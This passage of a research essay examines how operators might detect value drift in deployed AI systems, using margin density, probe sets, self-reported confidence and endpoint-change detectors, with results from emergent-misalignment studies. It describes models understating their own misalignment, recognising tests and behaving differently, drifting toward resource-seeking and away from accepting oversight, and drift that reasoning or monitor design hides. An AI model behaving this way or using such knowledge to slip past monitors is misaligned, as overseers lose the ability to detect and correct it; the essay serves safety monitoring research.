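Experiments on fine-tuned models show that self-reports can follow such a change. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether a model can report new value weights. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos according to five random weights on features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. In fresh conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each feature.

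The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that the models' choices implied. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights, so common sense doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. But a correlation of 0.5 means the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. The experiment also compared many weights at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether a model's reports would reflect a drop in one weight from 0.9 to 0.8.

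Reports of harmful tendencies are less reliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or on harmful legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of test questions.

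The internal evidence is also mixed. Kumaran found that pushing Gemma 4's internal state in a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers, which suggests that stated confidence and behaviour share a cause. But in a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the internal directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly independent, so fine-tuning could change one without the other.

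Teaching a model to describe itself better can also make its self-descriptions outdated. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, and the models' self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before.

### Whether a constant bias cancels

A biased report can still reveal a change. Suppose

stated confidence = actual consistency + bias

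where actual consistency is how often the system repeats its original choice. Then

change in stated confidence = change in actual consistency + change in bias

Kaplan argues that an AI judge with a consistent bias can still correctly measure how fine-tuning changes another model's answers, because the judge's errors cancel if they are the same before and after. That is a reasonable assumption for a separate judge, which doesn't change when the tested model does. But when a model reports its own confidence, fine-tuning can also change the errors in its reports, so they can't be assumed to cancel.

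Weckauff and colleagues' results offer the argument some support. The versions that always chose the aligned description still rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original model rated its own at 0.04. An operator who compared these ratings with the original model's would have seen a change, even though the versions greatly understated their misalignment.

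But Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, provide evidence that the bias can move. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful, then trained them on correct versions of the same material. Self-ratings and harmfulness had a strong overall correlation of 0.79. The averages across the three sizes are less reassuring:

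| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models retrained on correct trivia were slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code, but rated themselves as much less harmful. The corrective training had improved the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour, mainly in the two smaller models. The harmfulness scores and self-ratings come from different tests, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of bias, but a constant bias would not produce this pattern. The self-ratings also describe general character, and stated confidence in individual choices might behave differently.

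To show that the bias is constant, researchers would need several copies of a model with known amounts of drift in different directions. They would measure each copy's actual consistency by running each case many times, then ask it to rate its confidence. If cases with 70% consistency received about the same rating in every copy, and cases with 98% consistency received a higher one, operators could trust a change in the ratings. The test should include copies with unrelated training, which might change how a model talks about confidence without changing its values.

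A firm that rents a model can't make such copies, but it can check at release whether the model gives different confidence ratings to cases it decides more and less consistently. It could also give the system's recent choices to a separate model that stays fixed. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, an outside model that read a record of another model's behaviour predicted that model's other behaviour better (a correlation of 0.28) than the model itself did from the same record (0.19).

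### A steady 90%

Suppose the sales assistant samples its answers, and drift reduces how often it mentions the cheaper plan from 98% to 70%. Both before and after the drift, it reports 90% confidence that it will mention the plan.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual consistency | 98% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Bias | −8 points | +20 points |
| Logit gap equivalent to actual consistency | 3.9 | 0.8 |
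| Logit gap equivalent to stated confidence | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The assistant was underconfident and has become overconfident, and this 28-point change in bias exactly offsets the drift in its stated confidence. If every case in a probe set changed this way, the true margin density for a band from −1 to 1 would rise from 0% to 100%, but a monitor using stated confidence would show 0% both times.

The steady rating could have several causes. If 90% is the assistant's usual number, it would also give 90% to cases that were near ties at release, and operators could discover this before any drift. If the assistant is rating how well the plan suits the customer, its answer may still be accurate, and asking how strongly it prefers the plan might reveal the change. But if the drift has changed how the assistant reports its preferences, rewording the question may not help.

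Repeated runs would reveal the change in all these situations. Suppose operators run one case 20 times and raise an alarm if the assistant leaves out the plan at least three times. The chance of an alarm is about 0.7% at the original consistency and 96% after the drift. Operators could also run 100 such cases once each and expect about two omissions before the drift and 30 after it. The assistant would still prefer to mention the plan in every case, so the alarm would come before any preference flipped.

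## Telling changed values from changed inputs and changed software

The fourth premise is that when the number of close decisions rises, operators can tell whether value drift or something else caused it. On live traffic, they can rarely tell from the number alone, because many ordinary events also raise it.

### Other causes of a rise

Customers may bring harder cases, or an advertising campaign may attract a new kind of customer. The firm may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Its provider may quantize the model or move it to different hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to tokenizers, caching, routing and serving software. Any of these can alter a model's behaviour while its endpoint, the address through which customers reach it,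 still performs normally on the usual measures of speed and uptime.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's responses. Nobody noticed for weeks, although at their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

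Unlike the bugs, a new system prompt can cause value drift. If the prompt includes an instruction for the sales assistant to favour expensive plans, the system as a whole gives revenue more weight. An instruction only to shorten replies may move the margins just as far without changing how the assistant weighs revenue or anything else.

A change in the mix of customers alone can raise margin density. Suppose 90% of the assistant's customers want a single phone line and 10% want a family bundle. The logit gaps average 4 for single lines and 2 for bundles, where it is less obvious that a cheaper bundle would do. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the band again runs from −1 to 1.

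| Situation | Share of bundles | Density, single lines | Density, bundles | Overall density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10% | 0.135% | 15.7% | 1.7% |
| More families, same model | 40% | 0.135% | 15.7% | 6.4% |
| Same customers, every gap lower by 0.95 | 10% | 2.0% | 46% | 6.4% |
| Fewer families, every gap lower by 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 1.7% |

More families and a substantial drift each raise overall density to 6.4%. In the last row, a change in the mix completely hides a drift. Counting choices instead of margins wouldn't help, because the extra families alone would raise the share of customers who don't hear about the cheaper plan from 0.23% to 0.91%.

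Operators can correct for changes in the mix by calculating density separately for each category and weighting the results by the original shares. The density in the second row is then 1.7% again, and in the last row it is 3.6%. But this works only if the cases within each category stay similar to the original ones. If a price war leaves all the family bundles costing nearly the same, more of those decisions will be close, and the weighting won't remove the resulting rise in density.

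Testing whether the inputs have changed is of limited use, because live traffic nearly always changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test found a highly statistically significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

A test can also miss a change that matters. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) shows that methods that examine each feature separately can't detect a change in how the features go together. For instance, the assistant's customers might have the same range of budgets and data use as before, while the heavy users are now the ones with little money. Those cases are harder, but a test that checks budget and data use separately would miss the change.

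### What a probe set removes and what it loses

A fixed probe set rules out changed inputs as a cause. If the gaps on the same thousand cases have shrunk since last month by more than the noise floor, something about the system has changed.

Operators can narrow down the cause by restoring one component at a time. If they run the probe set on the current model with last month's system prompt and the gaps recover, the change in prompt had narrowed them. A firm that runs its own model can also restore the earlier quantization and hardware, but a firm that uses a provider's model can restore only its own prompt, memory and settings, so it can't tell retraining by the provider from a change in the provider's software.

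However, a probe set covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include or that came up when the operators sampled their traffic. If drift affects a kind of case that makes up 0.5% of traffic, a probe set of 200 randomly sampled cases has a 37% chance of containing no such cases. With 1,000 cases, the chance is below 1%, but the set would still contain only about five of them. Cases from new products and new kinds of customer will be missing until someone adds them.

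Probes can also miss changed values because of their format. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat evaluations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a probe set made only of chat questions would have missed the problem.

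A model might also recognise a probe set as a test and behave differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition inside six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find the direction in the model's internal state that separated the two kinds of prompt. In every model, this direction also distinguished real users' messages from benchmark questions, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

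At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Operators therefore can't rule out test recognition by reading the answers. The evidence is limited, though, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, which may account for part of the separation. The study also didn't examine whether recognition changed the models' choices.

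Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its output too often included statements that the model was being tested. Kaplan's results are more reassuring, since the probes that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, though Kaplan could not rule out an effect.

Building probes from real cases is probably the best way to keep a model from recognizing them as tests. The UK's AI Security Institute compares its test scenarios with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, to measure whether models can tell the two apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. Realistic probes are easier to build for a sales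 assistant, because the firm can replay past conversations with the customers' details changed.

### Methods that detect any change

Some monitoring methods use fixed prompts to detect whether anything has changed behind an endpoint. They are far more sensitive than a probe set about values needs to be, and the drawback is that they also detect changes unrelated to values.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These figures fluctuate between identical requests, so the method averages each token's log-probability over repeated requests and compares two periods:

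S = (1/n) Σᵢ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|

Here n is the number of distinct tokens that appeared. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates S after each shuffle.

The researchers tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five open models. They made the copies by fine-tuning the models, pruning them (deleting some parameters) or adding random noise. The method separated altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915. Asking the models 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, and hourly checks cost about $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example, but was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the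 parameters much less.

The availability of log-probabilities is a bigger limitation. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. This also limits any monitor that depends on logit gaps.

The researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked several providers about the early ones, but none explained them. Nebius AI replied only that it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. This raised the same alarm as retraining the model would have.

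An alarm of this kind shows operators when to investigate, but not whether values have changed, because responding to the letter "x" involves no choice between values. The absence of an alarm can be more informative. If margin density rises on live traffic while log-probability tracking shows no change, the more likely cause is a change in what customers are sending. Operators would still have to rule out changes to their own prompt or to the assistant's memory, because a test that sends only "x" includes neither.

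### Why near ties are sensitive but unspecific

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues use prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the most likely, which they call border inputs. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a very small change to a model becomes impossible to detect from sampled tokens alone on a prompt where one token leads. On border inputs, detectability instead grows without limit for almost any kind of change.

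The case of two tokens shows why. Let g be the gap between them, τ the temperature, and p the probability of the leading token. If the gap shifts by a small amount δ, the squared ratio of signal to sampling noise over n samples is

n · p(1 − p) · δ² / τ²

With a tie, p is one half whatever the temperature, so the ratio grows as τ shrinks. With a positive gap, p(1 − p) falls roughly as fast as e^(−g/τ), which outpaces the shrinking τ² and takes the ratio to zero. This is how often the model gives the leading answer before and after a shift of 0.1:

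| Temperature | Starting from a tie | Starting from a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 52.5% | 73.1% → 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 73.1% | 99.995% → 99.998% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Rounding and small fluctuations in the computation make exact ties common in practice, though they should be extremely rare. To find them, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Later checks repeat a few of these prompts to detect changes in the mix of answers. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

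Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Margin density counts decisions near a tie. The theorem shows why these are attractive to monitor but hard to interpret, because they are the most sensitive to changes in values and also to changes that have nothing to do with values. Any change can flip an exact tie, including quantization, a different processor or one step of training on irrelevant text. If a software change adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the gaps, it flips about half of the tied decisions but only about one in 2,300 of those with a gap of 1. When decisions that began with a gap of 3 become close, ordinary noise is a much less likely explanation.

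Operators who can read logits can include clear-cut decisions in the probe set as well as near ties, and measure how far the logit gaps move long before any of those decisions becomes close. The theorem concerns sampled answers, but when operators measure the gap directly, a shift of 0.1 is as easy to detect at a gap of 4 as at a tie if the noise is the same.

### When only the right answer changes

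Margin monitoring raises alarms that have too many possible causes. It also cannot detect a change in the right answer when the inputs and the model stay the same.

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes real drift, a change in the correct labels for given inputs, from virtual drift, a change in the inputs themselves. There is no real drift if the label Y is independent of time given the inputs X, meaning that once the inputs are known, knowing the date doesn't help to predict the label. There is no virtual drift if X is independent of time.

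Real drift is much harder to detect than virtual drift. Virtual drift has a universal detector, meaning one that raises correct alarms with high probability on any data stream if it has enough cases. No such detector exists for real drift, even when every label is available, because detecting it amounts to testing whether two variables are independent given a third, and no test can do that well for every possible distribution.

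Watching a classifier's errors doesn't solve this problem. For a classifier too simple for its data, Hinder and colleagues construct a stream in which the correct labels change while the best available classifier and its error rate stay the same. They also construct one in which the error rate changes while the labelling rule stays fixed. They advise using an unsupervised detector to find when something changed, then a suitable labelled test to find out whether the change was real drift. MD3 also runs its labelled check after detecting a possible change.

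Without labels, the limit is simpler and has no exceptions. A fixed model's score depends only on the input. If the inputs come from the same distribution as before, so do the scores, and so does any statistic calculated from them, including margin density. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, puts a number on this. Suppose a detector sees only the scores and has to decide whether a batch of cases comes from before or after a change. Then

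best possible balanced accuracy = at most ½ (1 + δ)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on the two periods. δ measures how much the inputs differ between the periods, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. No detector can have a balanced accuracy above 55% if δ is 0.1, or above 50%, the same as random guessing, if δ is 0.

Sanderink checked the bound on a standard collection of images. The average of a model's uncertainty scores detected visible corruption of the images with an AUC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.500. Solozobov obtained the same result with 1.37 million loans. Changing which loans counted as defaults, while keeping the applicants' details the same, produced exactly zero change in four different monitors in every period. These zeros follow from the set-up, since none of the monitors'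 inputs had changed, so they illustrate the limit but add no evidence for it.

The bound assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't cover value drift. If the model changes, different functions produce the scores before and after, and the scores can differ even when δ is 0. A probe set can therefore reveal value drift without new labels, but it can miss drift if opposite changes cancel in the total or if the drift affects only cases outside the set.

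The limit does apply when people's values change and the model doesn't. Suppose the assistant never mentions that a contract renews automatically, and at release almost nobody minds. Two years later, most customers and a regulator consider the omission deceptive. The assistant's weights and its gap on the case haven't changed, so the decision still looks as clear-cut as it did at release. The system hasn't drifted under the definition used for value drift, but its choices have become unacceptable.

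In live traffic, such a change would probably also alter the inputs, because customers who feel deceived complain or ask different questions. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this combined change in inputs and correct answers mixture drift, and notes that it can be detected without labels. But the detector responds to the changed questions, not to the changed norm. A probe set lacks even this indirect evidence because its inputs are fixed, which is exactly the condition under which the limit applies.

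Only fresh judgments from people can fill this gap. The equivalent in finance is waiting for outcomes. Sanderink found that average uncertainty scores were nearly useless for recognising when a stock-ranking model had stopped working, with an AUC of about 0.55, while a measure based on the stocks' performance in the first five days after each ranking reached 0.796. The assistant's operators could ask a panel of customers every few months which choices they now consider right.

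### Making the signal specific to values

When the probe set shows a change, operators still need to know whether values or software caused it. A promising approach is to refine the control questions described earlier by pairing each probe that involves a value with its own neutral probe. The neutral probe has the same length and format and a similar gap at release, but the value isn't at stake. For example, one probe might offer a choice between a plan that suits the customer and a plan that earns a higher commission. Its neutral partner could offer two plans with equal price and commission, only one of which has the data allowance the customer asked for.

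As with the control questions, only a shift in values should move the two sets apart. If both start with a mean gap of 3, the results might look like this:

| Event | Mean gap, value probes | Mean gap, neutral probes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Quantization shrinks every gap by 20% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Revenue gains weight | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.92 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

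Margins from the value probes alone aren't enough to tell the second row from the third. The neutral and value probes have to start with matching gaps because quantization shrinks a large gap by more than a small one. If the neutral probes had started at 6, their gap would have fallen by 1.2 and the value probes' gap by 0.6, a difference that has nothing to do with values.

Neutral probes also help distinguish value drift from falling competence. If the assistant has begun to misread price lists, it will do worse on neutral probes that require reading one.

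The method's weakness is that few choices are entirely neutral, and drift can spread. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions. If drift moves the neutral probes too, comparing the sets will cancel part of the real change. Operators should look at each set separately as well as at the ratio.

Kaplan applied similar logic to training rather than to probes. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice changes a model's parameters just as fine-tuning on harmful advice does, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of the advice being harmful. The harmful advice caused a far larger shift. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model and, as expected, found a difference of zero. Any set of probes needs to pass that test before its alarms can be trusted.

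Operators can go further and measure the trade-off itself. Suppose the assistant's gap in favour of the cheaper plan is roughly

gap = a × (euros the customer saves) − b × (euros of commission the firm loses) + c

They can present the same customer twice and change only the commission. The difference between the two gaps gives *b*. The constant *c* cancels, as does any constant preference for a label. Changing only the saving gives *a* in the same way. The ratio *b*/*a* shows how much a euro of commission counts relative to a euro of savings.

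If a is 0.10 and b is 0.04, the ratio is 0.4. Quantization that shrinks every gap by 20% reduces a to 0.08 and b to 0.032, so the ratio stays at 0.4. If revenue gains weight and b rises to 0.06 while a stays at 0.10, the ratio becomes 0.6. A change in the ratio is close to the definition of value drift, and a uniform change in scale can't produce or hide one. However, real gaps may not follow a straight line, and the method requires the assistant to see the commission. If training has taught the assistant to prefer expensive plans, varying the commission may have no effect, and operators would have to vary the price instead.

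Sorting the gaps by the value at stake also makes the signal more specific. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found that the model had clearly shifted on two of them, although its overall score didn't move. The two were self-interest, such as seeking more resources than a task needs, and acceptance of human oversight.

However, sorting creates more chances for a false alarm. If operators test seven independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 30%. Kaplan dealt with this by writing new questions for the two dimensions and reporting only the results from those questions. Operators can similarly reserve a second set of probes only for checking alarms. Rewordings of one question don't count as separate evidence, so Kaplan treated each question, with its six paraphrases, as a single unit.

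The direction of movement is further evidence. Random noise from software should lower about as many gaps as it raises. If 140 of 200 value probes move towards revenue, noise alone is a very poor explanation, because it would be expected to move about 100 that way, with a standard deviation of about 7. *A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for ordinary classifiers that reports which class is expanding at the decision boundary, but it needs correct labels. A probe set doesn't need them, because the option that the system preferred at release serves as the reference.

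Compression and irrelevant text have also pushed decisions mostly one way in some experiments, so a shared direction doesn't prove that values have changed. Operators can guard against the simplest case, a general pull towards one answer, by balancing the probes. If "yes" serves the customer in half of them and "no" does in the other half, a general pull towards "no" will cancel out, but a pull towards revenue won't.

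To test the fourth premise directly, researchers would quantize one copy of a model, run another on different hardware, fine-tune a third on harmless text and train a fourth to favour revenue. They would then check whether the matched probes flagged only the revenue-trained copy. The controlled tests of log-probability tracking and border inputs included fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, but not quantization or different hardware. Both methods are also designed to detect any change, so their results don't show whether a signal would respond to the revenue-trained copy alone.

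## Whether warning came before misbehaviour in models trained to drift

The first premise is that a system's values change gradually, and the fifth is that an alarm leaves enough time to act. Testing these premises requires a model whose values are changing in a known way and a record of when its behaviour changed. Companies publish almost nothing of this kind about deployed systems, so most of the evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to behave badly. Several teams tracked such models' internal states, and a few tracked the probabilities of their answers. None appears to have counted close decisions, so no experiment shows directly whether margin density would have risen before the misbehaviour.

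### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples with hidden security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Training on the same code mostly didn't have this effect when it was presented as material for a security course, so the model seems to have learned from the intent that the examples implied.

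Emergent misalignment is useful for testing a monitor because researchers know when the change began and can control its strength. The misbehaviour also appears in choices that the training never covered, as it would if a shift in values caused it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the term strictly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Under their definition, if a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, or makes mistakes because it has become less capable, that doesn't count as emergent misalignment.

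In the usual test, the model answers open-ended questions and a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Coherent answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. The result depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The choice of test therefore partly determines when misbehaviour is judged to have begun, and so how far ahead a warning appears to have come.

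In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it consistently across repeated runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Most of the monitoring experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the largest systems.

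### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kaplan varied the strength of the drift in small steps by changing the share of training answers that were subtly harmful, from 0% to 100%. Each time, he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training.

Kaplan then tested the models on subjects other than medicine. He used thirty questions, each in six wordings, to measure self-interest by whether the model declined resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Another model classified the answers. Kaplan measured drift as the difference in the share of aligned answers between each model and the one trained only on correct advice. He also measured how far each model's internal state had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement in the model trained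 entirely on harmful data.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on (points) | Self-interest, reasoning off (points) | Internal power-seeking reading | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | 2% | 42% |
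| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift in self-interest up to 75% harmful data, although the test could detect a fall of about three points. At 90%, the share of aligned answers fell by about nine points. With reasoning off, the same models drifted steadily, by about 5 points at 25% harmful data, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%, though the 5-point change was too small to distinguish from noise. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, also drifted, by 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

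These results give the first premise limited support. When the model answered directly, more harmful data produced more drift, without a sudden jump. But each row describes a separate model trained from the same starting point, so the table doesn't show how one model changes over time.

When the model reasoned briefly before answering, most of the drift no longer showed in its answers. In a separate run with the 75% model, self-interest had drifted by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less of it, and Kaplan is less certain of that result. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model wasn't reaching a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then concealing it.

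One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again. Reasoning also made every version's answers more aligned, which left less room for differences at the top of the scale. Kaplan notes that this ceiling effect can explain only part of a 30-point gap.

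The internal reading was sensitive but not specific. Training on correct advice alone shifted it by about twice the additional shift caused by harmful content, although correct advice didn't make the model more self-interested. Readings from two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. At 25% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had moved by 20%, but the difference between seeds on that trait was 16%, so an alarm at that level would be unreliable.

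Kaplan also checked whether the models might have behaved well because they recognised a test. Two AI judges rated the probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. But across the 30 self-interest questions, these ratings had essentially no correlation with the amount of drift. The medical models mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of probes, about as often as the original model. This makes test recognition an unlikely explanation for the results, but Kaplan didn't study a model that hides its drift on purpose.

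### What a margin monitor might have recorded

Kaplan didn't measure logit gaps or margin density, so nobody knows what a margin monitor would have recorded. The published rates of aligned answers do allow a rough estimate.

With reasoning off, the version trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 88% of the time, and the version trained on 50% harmful data did so 73% of the time. A rate of 73% is equivalent to a logit gap of 1, so if every question had behaved alike, their margins would only then have reached the edge of a band from −1 to 1. By then, the share of answers that weren't aligned had risen from 12% to 27%, so an operator who counted bad answers would have noticed the drift at about the same percentage of harmful data.

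The questions almost certainly didn't all behave alike, and the average doesn't show how they differed. A fall of 15 points could mean that the model became slightly less reliable on every question, which would bring many decisions closer to flipping. It could also mean that the model completely reversed its answer on about one question in seven and stayed firm on the rest, in which case few decisions may have been close. The third premise holds only in the first case. Each model answered each question 12 times and Kaplan published the label for every reply, so counting the questions that received mixed answers at each dose could help to distinguish the two cases.

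With reasoning on, a margin monitor would probably have recorded little change up to 75% harmful data. The margin at the final answer mostly reflects a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. Agreement across repeated runs would hardly have changed either, because the model gave the aligned answer about 97% of the time at 0% harmful data and 95% at 75%. Kaplan trained no model on between 75% and 90% harmful data, so it is unclear whether close decisions became more common within that range or the change was abrupt.

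Running the probes with reasoning off looks more promising. The drift was then clear at 50% harmful data, while answers given with reasoning on didn't change detectably until 90%. An operator whose customers use the model with reasoning on might therefore learn of a problem before it affects those customers. The warning would also matter if the operator later shortened the reasoning to save money, since that alone could expose the drift.

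This advantage may depend on how the drift arises. If reasoning hid the drift only because the training examples contained no reasoning, then training on examples with reasoning could change both modes at once. Kaplan proposes fine-tuning on such examples to test this. Also, if the harmful share never rose above 75%, an alarm at 50% would correctly indicate the model's disposition, but customers using full reasoning might never see the misbehaviour it warned of.

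### An accurate alarm that was rarely early

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They followed individual models during training instead of comparing finished ones. Kaplan used their method for the internal readings.

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, the researchers gave the original model instructions to display it and instructions to do the opposite. The average difference between the model's internal states under the two sets of instructions gives a direction for that trait. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's internal state had moved along each direction since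 the start of training. A statistical model then used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted this predictor on fine-tuning runs with four datasets and tested it on runs with three others. The test covered 468 checkpoints, which are saved copies of four models at successive stages of training. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The predictor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989.

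Its timing was less impressive. In 24 of the 36 runs, the model eventually became dangerous:

| First alarm | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Before the model crossed the 6% line | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After the model crossed it | 4 |

The alarm came before the model crossed into misbehaviour in four of 24 runs and at the same time in 16. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues describe the monitor as a way to decide when to run a full behavioural test that takes little compute, not as consistent advance warning. The longest leads came from a Llama model trained on risky financial advice, where the alarm was early by an average of ten steps, or one checkpoint.

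These figures are imprecise. With a checkpoint only every ten steps, a lead of a few steps would usually count as zero. The behavioural test used one answer to each of 72 questions, so a model crossed the 6% line when about five answers were misaligned. One more or one fewer misaligned answer could move the crossing to a different checkpoint.

All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so the scoring counted early warnings as mistakes. The same problem affected the tests of margin-density detectors on ordinary classifiers. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that an alarm can also detect failures well without giving early warning, using a simpler failure in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. For one Mistral model, the alarm detected 99% of failures but flagged about as many tokens in the period just before a loop as in the period before that, so it gave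 no clear sign that a loop was coming. A study of margin monitoring should therefore report how often alarms come before the misbehaviour, as well as how often they are correct.

Nghiem and colleagues' results also show why a single measure of drift can mislead. Two of their Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis of drift, which combines the seven traits into one number. The run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the run trained on subtle misinformation gave them 29.2% of the time. A monitor that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven traits missed 1.8%. Margin density is also a single number, so it could fail in the same way.

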